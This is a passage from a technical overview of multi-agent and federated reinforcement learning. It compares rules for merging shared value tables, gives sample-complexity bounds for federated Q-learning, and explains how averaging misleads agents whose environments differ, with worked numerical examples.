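If the reports are admissible, the maximum is the best of the three rules. Since neither 4 nor 6 exceeds the true cost, the larger one must be at least as close to it. The maximum also avoids two problems that affected the small teams. It doesn't dilute what one agent learned, whereas averaging a 6 with nine unchanged 4s gives only 4.2. It also doesn't count evidence twice, because the maximum is still 6 if two agents pass on the same 6. The minimum is also admissible, but it keeps the estimate of whichever agent has learned least.

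A single mistaken report of 12 reverses the ranking. The maximum becomes 12, while the average is 7.3, which is close to the true cost of 7 but slightly above it and so no longer admissible. The section on faulty and hostile agents covers rules designed to resist such reports.

### Whether later updates can lower the 12

Suppose a shared table lists 12 for state S, and the best next state, one move away, has a correct estimate of 6. When an agent visits S, the LRTA* update replaces the 12 with 1 + 6 = 7, so one visit corrects the entry.

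But an agent has to visit S to correct its estimate. If S is one move from a junction, the route through S costs 8 but appears to cost 13. If the only other route costs 15, the agents choose the route through S and correct the estimate on the first trip. If the other route costs 10, they take it every time, waste two moves per trip, and never correct the estimate of 12. Korf's convergence proof requires admissible starting estimates for this reason.

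A different version of the update can raise an estimate but never lower it:

new h(s) = the larger of old h(s) and the minimum over s′ of [cost(s, s′) + h(s′)]

Bulitko and Lee note that with admissible estimates, never lowering a value can speed up learning. A value that is too low can then only improve. But at S the update compares 12 with 7 and keeps 12, however often agents visit. When the other route costs 15, the junction's own estimate also rises to 13, although its true cost is 8, and can't come down either.

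Repeated merging by maximum can cause the same problem even when each agent uses the ordinary LRTA* update. After the first merge, all three agents have 12 as their entry for S. If one of them visits S and corrects its entry to 7, the next merge restores the 12 from the other two. The merged entry falls only if all three agents correct theirs between merges. Merging by average would lower it to 10.3 after the single correction, and merging by minimum would lower it to 7.

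These examples favor the update that can lower values, but Thomas and Ruml (2026) showed in *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search* that original LRTA*, which uses that update, can loop forever if it looks more than one move ahead. Their example has six states in a row, with admissible estimates of 5, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 5. Each move costs 1, and the goal lies beyond either end.

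An agent in the fourth state looks two moves ahead. It finds a total of 2 + 1 = 3 to the left and 2 + 5 = 7 to the right. It writes 3, which was already the estimate, and steps left. The third state is a mirror image, so the agent writes 3 again and steps back. Nothing in the table has changed, so the agent goes back and forth forever.

The remedy also uses the estimates along the way. The third state's estimate is 3, so the fourth state's cost through it must be at least 1 + 3 = 4. Raising the fourth state's estimate to 4 lets the agent start filling the depression and eventually get out. But the remedy never lowers a value, so it would keep a mistaken 12. Looking only one move ahead is better for a team whose table may contain overestimates, because it avoids the loop without a raise-only update.

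### When the reports are noisy

Taking the maximum works for admissible cost estimates because they never exceed the true cost, so the highest is the closest. Reward estimates usually err in both directions. Suppose ten agents estimate a reward whose true value is 7, and each is independently equally likely to report 6 or 8. The maximum is 8 unless all ten report 6, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, while the average is centered on 7. Adding agents makes the maximum of admissible costs more accurate, but with noisy rewards it makes the maximum more likely to be an overestimate. Taking the maximum over actions in Q-learning creates a similar upward bias.

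Bulitko and Lee assume that an action always has the same result and cost. When costs are noisy, taking the maximum keeps the report from the agent that had the worst luck. If a delivery robot's route takes five minutes on most days but nine on a bad one, a table that only allows increases would list nine minutes permanently after one bad day.

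## Averaging value tables learned in the same environment

When value estimates can err in either direction, averaging lets the errors of different agents cancel. Federated Q-learning averages whole Q-tables. "Federated" means that each agent keeps its raw experience and sends only what it learned from it. Unlike Tan's hunters, each agent acts alone in its own copy of the environment. All the copies have the same rules and rewards, like ten identical warehouses with one robot in each. The robots' tables therefore differ only because their experience is limited. In this simple setting, researchers have proved how much agents gain by averaging and how often they need to do it.

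### One round of federated Q-learning

A round has five steps:

1. A server sends every agent the same Q-table.
2. Each agent trains alone for τ steps, making ordinary Q-learning updates to its own copy.
3. Each agent sends its whole table to the server.
4. The server averages the tables entry by entry.
5. The server sends the average back, and every agent replaces its own table with it.

If each agent trains for T steps in total, there are T/τ rounds.

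Woo and colleagues analyze two versions of this averaging. In the synchronous version, every agent has a simulator and updates every entry in its table at each step, drawing a fresh next state for each one. In the asynchronous version, each agent moves through its environment and updates only the entry for the move it just made.

### Where the speedup comes from

For the synchronous version, the number of samples that each agent needs is at most on the order of

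S × A / (K × (1 − γ)⁵ × ε²)

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, K the number of agents, γ the discount factor, and ε the largest error allowed in any entry of the final table. The bound omits logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant, so it shows how the number of samples grows but not how many a particular task needs. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), takes 32 times as many. Doubling the number of agents halves the number of samples each one needs, which is called a linear speedup.

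The speedup depends on the learning rate. A high learning rate removes old errors quickly but makes each entry noisier, because one lucky or unlucky move changes it more. Averaging K tables divides the variance of that noise by about K, so the agents can use a learning rate K times higher with about the same noise. Ignoring bootstrapping, a single agent with a learning rate of 0.01 needs 459 updates to reduce an entry's error to 1% of its starting value. Ten agents that average their tables can use a learning rate of 0.1, and each then needs only 44 updates.

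A higher learning rate also makes the agents' tables drift apart faster between rounds, so the agents have to average more often. With a learning rate of η, the proof allows an interval τ of at most

1 + (1/η) × the smaller of (1 − γ)/(8γ) and 1/K

For ten agents with a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.9, this gives an interval of at most 14 steps.

Chen and colleagues compare the federated bound with the known rate for a single agent, S × A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²). The federated bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), so it guarantees an advantage only if the number of agents exceeds the effective horizon, which is about 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. Smaller groups may well gain too, because the extra factor could come from the proof rather than the algorithm.

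### Covering the environment together

In the asynchronous version, an agent learns only about the state-action pairs it visits. A 2022 analysis by Khodadadian and colleagues required every agent to visit every pair. Its bound depended on the smallest share of moves that any agent devoted to any pair. If one robot in ten never entered a certain aisle, that share would be zero and the bound would be infinite.

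Woo and colleagues relaxed this requirement. They average each pair's share of moves over all the agents and take the smallest of these averages, μ_avg. If nine robots never make a certain turn and a tenth spends 5% of its moves on it, the average share for that turn is 0.5%. The guarantee holds as long as every pair's average is above zero, so the agents need to cover the environment only as a group.

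This works even though nine of the ten robots contribute an entry for a turn they have never made. Suppose the true value of the turn is 1, every table starts at 0, and the turn ends the trip, so there is no bootstrapping. In each round, the tenth robot makes the turn ten times with a learning rate of 0.1. Its entry rises to 0.65 in the first round, and averaging with nine zeros reduces this to 0.065.

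But the other nine robots begin the next round at 0.065 instead of zero, so the next average keeps the progress made so far. The gap to the true value shrinks by 6.5% in every round, to 0.51 after ten rounds and less than 0.01 after 70. The shared entry does reach the right value, but the tenth robot would have come as close in the fifth round on its own.

If no robot ever makes the turn, μ_avg is zero and the guarantee fails. In 2024, Woo, Shi, Joshi and Chi weakened the condition further for agents that learn from fixed records of past behavior. Salgia and Chi report that those agents together need to cover only the state-action pairs that an optimal policy would visit.

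### Weighting entries by visits

The slow progress in this example comes from giving all ten robots equal weight. Woo and colleagues measure the problem with C_het. For each agent and each state-action pair, they divide the share of the agent's moves spent on that pair by the average share across all agents, and C_het is the largest of these ratios. It measures differences in what the agents visit, since their environments all respond in the same way. C_het is 1 if all agents visit each pair equally often, and it can't exceed the number of agents.

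With equal averaging, each agent needs at most on the order of

C_het / (K × μ_avg × (1 − γ)⁵ × ε²)

samples once ε is small enough. With weights based on visits, C_het disappears:

1 / (K × μ_avg × (1 − γ)⁵ × ε²)

Both bounds leave out a start-up cost that depends on how long the agents take to settle into their usual pattern of visits.

In the turn example, C_het is 5%/0.5% = 10, which cancels the tenfold speedup from pooling K = 10 agents.

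Weighting still can't create evidence that no robot collected. Suppose the turn is the least visited pair in the warehouse. Leaving out the factors that all the bounds share, the weighted bound is 1/(10 × 0.005) = 20. The tenth robot learning alone would also have a bound of 1/0.05 = 20, while equal averaging has a bound of 200. So the weighted group learns this entry about as fast as its only visitor could alone, and the other nine robots get the result without making the turn. These are all upper bounds, so they do not prove that equal averaging must be ten times slower. But it can be slow, because with equal weights a single visitor among ten agents can never remove more than a tenth of the old error in one round.

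The simplest way to weight entries is by the number of trials. Suppose one agent has tried an action 90 times with an average result of 0.6, and another has tried it 10 times with an average of 0.2. The unweighted average is 0.4. Weighting by trials gives (90 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2)/100 = 0.56, which is the average one agent would have found from all 100 trials.

Weighting agents by their number of trials works for plain averages, but an entry in a Q-table is not a plain average. With a fixed learning rate η, each update keeps a fraction 1 − η of the previous value, so after n updates a fraction (1 − η)ⁿ of the starting value remains, including its error. Woo and colleagues therefore weight each agent in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ⁿ. With a learning rate of 0.05, an entry keeps 60% of its starting value after 10 updates but only 1% after 90. If one agent has made 10 updates and another 90, their weights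 are about 1.7 and 101, so the second agent gets 98% of the total weight, compared with 90% if agents are weighted by trials.

The count n includes only updates made since the last averaging round, because everything learned earlier is already in the table that all the agents received at the start of the round. This avoids the double counting that can occur when agents pass on one another's evidence. Sending the counts along with the values doubles the data per round.

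Woo and colleagues tested both rules on a small problem with two states, 20 actions and 20 agents. Each agent always took a single action that no other agent took, so it visited only two of the 40 state-action pairs. The agents averaged their value tables every 50 moves. Both rules reached the correct values, but equal averaging took much longer, even though each rule used its best learning rate.

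Weighted averaging reduced the error faster because it gave more weight to the agent that had visited each pair. Each agent visited each of its two pairs about 25 times per round. With equal averaging, 19 of the 20 tables had no new updates for a given pair, so at least 95% of the old error remained after each round. With weighted averaging and a learning rate of 0.05, the visiting agent's table got 16% of the total weight instead of 5%, and about 88% of the old error remained.

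The best averaging interval also differed between the two rules. When the agents averaged after every move, the rules performed almost equally, since one visit barely changes the weights. Equal averaging got worse as the interval grew. Weighted averaging improved up to an interval of about 50 moves, then got worse at 75 and 100 because the averaged values became noisier.

### Why averaging at the end is not enough

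Weights can correct for uneven experience, but they can't remove the upward bias that Q-learning gets from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. As in the earlier example of two actions worth 5, averaging reduces this bias only if the agents average before taking the maximum, so averaging once at the end doesn't correct the bias already in the tables.

How far the bias shrinks depends on the number of agents. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and each agent's estimate of each action is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The table gives the result that the agents can expect from each order:

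| Number of agents | Maximum first, then average | Average first, then maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.018 |

The bias in the last column falls with the square root of the number of agents, so halving it takes four times as many.

In federated Q-learning, agents take maxima over the shared averages right after each averaging round. As each agent then trains alone, its own noise builds up in its table, and each new maximum includes more of that noise.

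Salgia and Chi prove their lower bound on communication using an environment where this bias feeds back into the value estimate of the state that produced it. In one state, an agent chooses between two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and usually leaves the agent in the same state, but occasionally moves it permanently to a state with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of staying is about 96%, and both actions have a value of 7.5.

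The choice of action makes no difference, but the agent still takes the maximum of two noisy estimates and uses it to update the same two entries. If the maximum exceeds the average of the two estimates by 0.1 at every update, both entries end up 0.65 too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same excess accumulates over a longer horizon, and both entries end up 7.4 too high, on a true value of 75.

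Suppose each agent draws N samples for every pair of state and action. Salgia and Chi prove that if the number of rounds is below a constant times

1 / ((1 − γ) × log² N)

then in the worst environment, the expected error of the final table is at least

C / (√N × log³ N)

where C depends only on the discount factor. Apart from the logarithms, this minimum error falls at the same rate as the error of one agent learning alone, however many agents take part. The result also holds for agents that learn from their own moves instead of a simulator.

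### An algorithm that needs fewer rounds

The synchronous algorithm that Woo and colleagues analyzed needs up to about K/(1 − γ) rounds with many agents, so adding agents also adds rounds. Salgia and Chi designed Fed-DVR-Q, which reduces noise in two ways (DVR stands for "doubly variance reduced"). It needs only about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

One method replaces many small updates with a single large one. Each agent draws a batch of samples for every state-action pair, averages them, and makes one update. The agents then average their tables before any of them updates again, so no agent takes a maximum over a table whose recent noise comes only from its own samples.

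The other way uses a fixed reference table. At the start of each stage, the agents together draw many samples to estimate accurately how one update would change this table. After that, they need to estimate only how the current table's update differs from the reference table's, using the same samples for both.

Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The best values in the reference table are 10 for X and 0 for Y, so their average is 5, which the agents have already estimated accurately. In the current table the values are 10.4 and 0.2, with an average of 5.3. A single sample from the current table gives 10.4 or 0.2, and both are off from 5.3 by 5.1. The difference between the tables is 0.4 at X and 0.2 at Y. Adding the sampled difference to the known average of 5 gives 5.4 or 5.2, and both are off by 0.1.

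At the end of each stage, the current table becomes the new reference. Salgia and Chi set the batch sizes so that each stage halves the remaining error. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.5 and a target error of 0.1, their formulas give seven stages of 41 rounds, or 287 rounds in total. The total is the same for five agents as for 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, it rises to about 4,400.

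Agents also send less data in each round by sending only the change in each entry, randomly rounded to a few bits so that the rounded value equals the true change on average. For example, if the nearest allowed values are 0 and 1, a change of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Samples per agent | Rounds |
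|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with one agent | S × A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | None |
| Federated Q-learning | S × A / (K(1 − γ)⁵ε²) | K/(1 − γ) |
| Fed-DVR-Q | S × A / (K(1 − γ)³ε²) | 1/(1 − γ) |

With 100 agents and a discount factor of 0.99, the sample bound for ordinary federated Q-learning is no better than for a single agent, while the bound for Fed-DVR-Q is 10,000 times smaller. A factor of 100 comes from having more agents, and the other factor of 100 comes from reducing the noise, which also helps an agent that learns alone. No algorithm can improve on the Fed-DVR-Q bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

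In simulations with three states and two actions, five agents reached a smaller error and sent far fewer bits with Fed-DVR-Q than with the earlier algorithm. When Salgia and Chi raised the number of agents from 5 to 25, each agent needed proportionally fewer samples, and communication per agent stayed the same.

The disadvantage is that the batches are large. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten agents, the formula gives more than 2,300 samples of every pair for each update, times a logarithmic factor. The algorithm also needs a simulator that can start from any state. A robot in a real warehouse would have to drive to each junction thousands of times between rounds.

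### Learning without a discount

For a machine that runs for years, the average reward per step may matter more than how soon each reward arrives. In *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) present the first federated Q-learning algorithm for maximizing average reward.

Their agents still use a discount factor γ, but raise it toward 1 in stages. One schedule uses 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The agents multiply each reward by 1 − γ, which keeps all values between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, every entry in the table approaches the same number, the best possible average reward.

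In this schedule the agents average only once per stage. This is possible because the local updates are changed so that each agent takes the best next-state value from the last table all the agents shared, not from its own. Every maximum is therefore over averaged values, so an agent's own noise can't enter it between rounds.

The cost depends on how much the starting state matters. Under the best policy, a robot that starts beside the dock might collect 2 more units of reward in total than one that starts at the far end of the warehouse, no matter how long they both run. The largest such difference between any two states is the span, H. To estimate the best average reward to within ε, each agent needs on the order of

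S × A × H³ / (K × ε³)

samples, and the agents need about H/ε rounds, again up to logarithms. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of agents, but it does depend on the accuracy. Halving ε doubles the rounds and multiplies the samples by eight, because a discount factor closer to 1 is necessary to get closer to the true average.

Finding a policy that earns within ε of the best average is harder, and the bound rises to S × A × H⁵ / (K × ε⁵). Jiao and colleagues note that a single agent can do better with a more complicated method, published by Lee and colleagues in 2025, that needs about S × A × H² / ε² samples. With a span of 2 and an ε of 0.1, the federated bound per agent is lower only with more than 8,000 agents. The federated algorithm's advantage is that it is almost as simple as ordinary Q-learning.

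### What tabular theory leaves out

All of these results assume that the agents can keep a separate entry for every state and action. A robot that navigates by a black-and-white image of only 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰, so it needs a neural network to estimate values. Chen and colleagues write that guarantees for methods that don't use tables mostly cover simple functions, such as linear ones, and are still far from covering the deep networks used in practice.

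The theory also assumes that an agent can observe the full state. A hunter with no prey in view uses the same table entry for many situations, even though the best move may depend on where it last saw the prey. An agent may need its whole history to act well in such cases, and Chen and colleagues describe the theory for them as much less developed.

In the asynchronous results, each agent follows a fixed policy throughout training, so the proofs assume that the group covers the environment without showing how to achieve this. Real agents usually choose their moves from the table they are learning. After each round of averaging they all have the same table, and if they follow it closely, they will tend to visit the same places. Averaging could then reduce the variety of experience that made collective coverage possible. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues studied agents that choose their own moves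 and, as Salgia and Chi report, proved a linear speedup measured by the reward lost during training.

The error measure is also stricter than many tasks require. The bounds limit the largest error in the whole table, including entries for actions that no sensible agent would take. If two actions are worth 8 and 5, estimates of 12 and 9 are each off by 4 but still lead to the right choice.

The proofs assume that all agents report their tables correctly and that their environments respond in the same way. Chen and colleagues give personalized medicine as a case where the second assumption fails, because the same treatment can affect groups of patients differently. Treating all patients' data as if they came from one population can then give worse results than a method that allows for the differences.

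## Averaging values learned in different environments

Agents trained in different environments learn different value tables, even after unlimited training. Jin and colleagues study this case for agents that share the same states, actions and rewards, but whose environments respond differently to the same action. Their example is a drone that must fly well in different winds. They look for one shared policy with the highest average value across all the environments.

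Jin and colleagues' method, QAvg, repeatedly averages Q-tables, with E updates per round. They assume that each agent knows the probability of each response from its own environment, so the updates contain no sampling noise.

### The imaginary environment

The values QAvg learns are easiest to understand when the agents average after every update. Suppose that driving down an aisle takes a robot to a dock worth 10 in building 1, but to a dead end worth 0 in building 2. Without discounting, the robot in building 1 computes a value of 10 for driving down the aisle, the robot in building 2 computes 0, and the average is 5. A single robot would compute the same value in a building where the aisle led to the dock half the time and to the dead end otherwise.

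This is true of every entry, so the group learns as if it were one agent in a building with averaged behavior. Jin and colleagues call this the imaginary environment. If Pₖ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ in environment k, the imaginary environment has the probabilities

P̄(s′ | s, a) = (1/n) × [P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + Pₙ(s′ | s, a)]

It need not match any of the n real environments.

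Jin and colleagues prove that QAvg converges to the optimal Q-values of the imaginary environment even when agents make several updates between averages, provided that the learning rate falls over time. After t updates, the largest error in the averaged table is at most

16γE / ((1 − γ)³ × (t + E))

With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and four updates per round, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 576,000 updates. More updates per round slow convergence but don't change the final values. The error here is the distance from the imaginary environment's values, which can be far from those in the real environments.

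### Why merging once gives a different answer

Suppose two agents live in different worlds. Each starts outside a room and can either leave, for a reward of 8, or enter. The room has three doors. In world 1, door A leads to a reward of 10 and door B leads to an empty closet. In world 2, A and B are swapped. Door C leads to a reward of 6 in both worlds. Rewards are not discounted.

| Choice | World 1 | World 2 | One-shot merging | Repeated averaging |
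|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Enter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Door A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Door B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Door C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Two agents that train separately each learn that entering is worth 10. If they average their finished tables, the merged policy enters, because not entering is worth only 8. It then picks door C, which has a merged value of 6, while the next-best door has 5. It ends up with 6 when it could have had 8 by not entering. The value of 10 is correct only for an agent that goes on to open its own best door, which the merged policy doesn't do.

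With repeated averaging, the agents compute the value of entering from door values they have already averaged. The highest of these is 6, so they value entering at 6 and leave instead, which earns them 8. No shared policy can do better in this example.

This works only if the agents' tables stay close together between rounds. As soon as the agent in world 1 trains alone, its value for door A rises from 5 toward 10, and its value for entering follows. If the learning rate never falls and the agents update every entry at each step, the averaged value of entering settles at these levels:

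| Updates per round | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 8.73 | 6.10 |
| 10 | 9.95 | 7.12 |

At a learning rate of 0.5 with four updates per round, entering looks better than leaving, so the group makes the same mistake as with one-shot merging. A falling learning rate prevents this because the agents' estimates eventually change very little between rounds.

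*On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2024) studies the same method with sampled moves instead of known probabilities. It proves that for a wide range of learning rates, the error after T updates is at least proportional to E/((1 − γ)T). Agents that average after every ten updates therefore eventually need about ten times as many updates to reach a given accuracy as agents that average after each one.

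In Wang and colleagues' experiments with several updates per round, the error fell quickly at first, then rose again and leveled off. They think the early error comes mostly from the starting values and the later error from differences between environments. Starting with a high learning rate and then switching to a low one can therefore speed up training, if the agents can estimate when the error will start to rise.

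Differences between environments also limit the linear speedup from adding agents. With K agents, it lasts only while K(E − 1) stays below a threshold on the order of

1 / (κ × ε × (1 − γ)²)

where ε is the allowed error and κ is the largest gap between a transition probability in any one environment and the average. With κ and ε both at 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 10,000, leaving out constants. A hundred agents could then make about 100 updates per round. Above the threshold, the bound on samples per agent no longer depends on K, so it guarantees no benefit from further agents.

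Whether agents merge once or average repeatedly can matter much less than it does in the room. Jin and colleagues trained five agents to reach a goal on a small grid without falling off a cliff, each in an environment with a different wind. Repeated averaging scored 129.55 with anywhere from one to 16 updates per round, and one-shot merging scored 129.12. The scores are probably close because the wind changes how often an agent slips but seldom changes which move is best.

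### A route that works in neither building

Even the exact values of the imaginary environment can be badly wrong for the real ones. Suppose a robot earns 10 for getting from a loading bay through a corridor to a dock. In building 1, the door from the bay to the corridor is open, but the door from the corridor to the dock is locked. In building 2, the first door is locked and the second is open. A robot that pushes a locked door stays where it is. The robot can't get from the bay to the dock in either building, so the route is worth 0 in both.

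In the imaginary building, each push on a door works half the time, so a robot that keeps pushing gets through both. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor's value V satisfies

V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V)

which gives 8.2. The same calculation for the bay gives 6.7. If the robot could instead hand its parcel to a courier at the bay for a reward of 5, QAvg would still prefer the doors. The robot in building 1 would then get stuck in the corridor and the robot in building 2 in the bay, and both would earn nothing.

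Averaging the transitions treats a fixed difference between buildings as a random outcome, redrawn on every attempt. Trying again therefore helps in the imaginary building, although it is useless in the real ones. This problem does not arise if any trip includes at most one move whose results differ between environments. The room met this condition because only the choice of door had different results, and the agent chose once.

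The locked-door example also contradicts Lemma 1 in Jin and colleagues' paper, which states that for every policy and starting state, the average of the real values is at least as high as the value in the imaginary environment. Here the average is 0 and the imaginary value is 6.7.

The proof wrongly assumes that the average chance of completing a sequence of moves is at least as high as the chance in the imaginary environment. For the two doors, the chance of getting through both on the first try is 1 × 0 = 0 in building 1 and 0 × 1 = 0 in building 2, so the average is 0. In the imaginary building it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The inequality would hold if each environment had a single probability that applied to every move. If that probability were 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, the average chance of completing two moves would be 0.5, compared with 0.25 in the imaginary environment. But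 the inequality fails when different moves are possible in different environments.

The reverse inequality doesn't hold in general either. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing each reward R with 1 − R changes every value V to 1/(1 − γ) − V, so any case where the imaginary value is too high becomes one where it is too low.

Jin and colleagues used Lemma 1 to argue that QAvg learns the policy whose average value has the highest guaranteed minimum. That argument fails, but they don't use the lemma to prove convergence or to bound how far the imaginary values can be from the real average.

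### How different the environments can be

The bound depends on a measure of environmental heterogeneity:

κ₁ = the maximum, over states s and policies π, of the sum over all next states s′ and environments i of |Pᵢ(s′ | s) − P̄(s′ | s)|

The probabilities here are those of reaching s′ from s when the agent follows π. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's average value across the real environments differs from its value in the imaginary one by at most

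γκ₁ / (1 − γ)²

Suppose two buildings differ only in one aisle, which is blocked 1% of the time in one and 2% in the other. In each building, the probabilities of getting through and of being blocked both differ from the average by 0.5 percentage points. Adding up the four differences gives a κ₁ of 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.9, the imaginary value is off by at most 90 × 0.02 = 1.8, on a scale where no value exceeds 10.

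So on average, the best policy for the imaginary environment is worse than the best shared policy by at most twice that amount, or 3.6. For the two locked doors, κ₁ is 2 and the bound is 180, which is uninformative because values can't exceed 10.

κ₁ sums the differences over all environments, so it grows with the number of agents even if the environments are no more varied. The proof would work just as well with the largest difference for any single environment, which would avoid this growth.

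Measured losses can be far smaller than the bound. In one test, Jin and colleagues generated five random environments, each mixing a shared environment with one unique to it. As the unique share rose from zero to 80%, the learned policy's score in the shared environment fell from 35.42 to 33.29, a loss of 6%. But randomly generated differences are unlikely to do as much harm as those in the two-door example, so this test is weak evidence about the worst case.

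### When a random choice beats every fixed one

An agent in a single environment never needs to act randomly to get the highest value, but *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy shared across environments that respond differently to its actions sometimes does.

In one example, two agents each start in a state with two actions, "left" and "right". Only "right" in world 1 and only "left" in world 2 lead to a state that gives a reward of 10 at every step from then on. The other action leaves the agent where it is, with no reward.

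With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that picks the correct action at once earns 90. A policy of always going left earns 90 in world 2 and 0 in world 1, for an average of 45, and always going right gives the same average. An agent that flips a coin at every step eventually gets out of either world, and earns about 82 on average in each.

A policy with memory can do better still. If both agents try left once and switch to right when it fails, they earn 90 and 81, an average of 85.5. Labbi and colleagues use a different example to prove that a policy based on the agent's history can beat every policy based only on the current state.

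In the imaginary environment, either action works half the time, so QAvg assigns both a value of 82. That is correct for an agent that flips a coin in a real environment. But an agent that follows a Q-table normally takes the action with the highest value, so it needs a rule for breaking ties. If the rule always picks left, the average is 45 instead of 82.

Labbi and colleagues' method pools the parameters that set the probability of each action, instead of pooling values, so it can learn a random policy. It learned better policies than federated Q-learning in a small grid and a randomly generated environment, both altered so that different agents needed opposite actions to reach a lasting reward. These environments were designed to require randomness, so the results don't show how often real tasks require it.

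The need for randomness comes from differences in how the environments respond to actions, not from differences in their rewards. Labbi and colleagues show that if only the rewards differ, the problem reduces to a single ordinary environment with averaged rewards, where a deterministic policy can do as well as any other.

### When both responses and rewards differ

*Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) analyzes agents whose environments differ in both rewards and transitions. Its method, FedSARSA, is based on SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but bootstraps from the action the agent takes next instead of the action with the highest estimated value. FedSARSA estimates each value as a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and the agents average those weights.

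Zhang and colleagues measure separately how much the environments differ in their responses and in their rewards. They prove that, for every agent, the gap between the shared policy and the best policy is at most proportional to these differences. More agents also speed up learning. They caution that when the differences are large, an agent may do better on its own than by pooling.

Their error bound includes a term that remains even if the agents average after every update, because each agent has a different best policy. Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2025), in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, instead show that the averaging settles at weights where the agents' expected updates average to zero, although each agent alone would still move away from them.

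The shared values do not exactly match those of the imaginary environment. An agent updates the value of an action in a state only when it takes that action there, so agents that do so more often have more influence on the shared value. Suppose an action ends the task and gives a reward of 1 in the first agent's environment and 0 in the second's. If the first agent takes it three times as often, the shared value settles at 0.75 instead of 0.5. This can happen even when both agents follow the same policy, because one environment may lead its agent to that state more often than the other.

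The proof requires the policy to change only slightly when the values change. Without such a condition, even a single SARSA agent may never converge, because each change in its policy changes the experience it learns from.

### Giving each agent a private part

In the room, the best shared policy earns 8, but an agent that knew which world it was in could open the right door and earn 10. Jin and colleagues try to close this gap by giving each agent an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes its environment and that a neural network takes as input along with the state. The agents average all of the network's weights but keep their embeddings private, so the same network can choose door A for one agent and door B for another.

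Jin and colleagues tested agents with private embeddings on simulated control tasks, such as balancing poles of different lengths and running with legs of different lengths. On average, these agents did better in their own environments than agents that shared everything.

The embedding also makes it easier to move to a new environment. A new agent starts with an average of the existing embeddings and adjusts only the embedding, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In the experiments, this worked better than adjusting the whole network. The embedding contains only a few numbers, so the agent needs little experience to learn them, and keeping the other weights fixed preserves what the network learned from the other agents.

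*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes weighting the average by how similar the agents' environments are. Agents from world 1 would then learn mostly from one another and keep a high value for door A. However, they would first have to find out which environments resemble their own, without seeing one another's experience.

### One critic for many environments

Values from different environments can also be averaged when there is only one agent and no separate estimates to merge. Developers often train a single policy in many variants of a task at once, such as different levels of a video game, and use one critic for all of them. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng et al., 2026) studies what happens when the critic can't tell the variants apart. The critic then has to give one value to situations that are worth different amounts, and the best fit is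 the average of their values.

For environment z, Liu and colleagues define the value mismatch as

e_z(s) = V_z(s) − V̄(s)

where V_z(s) is the value of state s in that environment and V̄(s) is the average over all environments in which the policy meets that state. Since training favors actions whose reward exceeds the critic's value, the mismatch makes actions look better than they are in easy environments and worse in hard ones.

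One of their examples has an easy and a hard environment that are equally common. The better action gives a reward of 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, and the worse action gives 0.9 and 0. If the policy currently picks each action half the time, the average value is 0.95 in the easy environment, 0.1 in the hard one and 0.525 overall.

| What happened | Reward | Reward minus shared value | Reward minus own environment's value |
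|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, better action | 1 | +0.475 | +0.05 |
| Easy, worse action | 0.9 | +0.375 | −0.05 |
| Hard, better action | 0.2 | −0.325 | +0.10 |
| Hard, worse action | 0 | −0.525 | −0.10 |

With the shared value, training encourages the worse action in the easy environment and discourages the better one in the hard environment. On average, the better action still gets +0.075 and the worse one −0.075 in both columns, so both critics move the policy in the same direction. But the shared critic's updates are large and often go the wrong way.

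The problem persists as the policy improves. Once the policy almost always picks the better action, the shared value is about 0.6, so the worse action in the easy environment gets +0.3 and the better action in the hard one gets −0.4.

Liu and colleagues analyze this with bandits, tasks where the agent makes one choice and receives its reward immediately. Assuming that the same action is best in every environment and that the critic's values are exact, they prove that the policy eventually learns the best action whether the critic keeps separate values for each environment or one shared value. With separate values, every update after some point improves the policy. With a shared value, some updates continue to make the policy worse however long training runs, unless the best action gives the same reward in every environment. These setbacks shrink over time, but real training stops after a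 limited number of updates, so they can leave the final policy worse.

They address this by giving the critic, but not the policy, an index number for the current environment. They tried two designs. One uses the index to rescale and shift the critic's internal features, and the other gives the critic a separate output for each environment.

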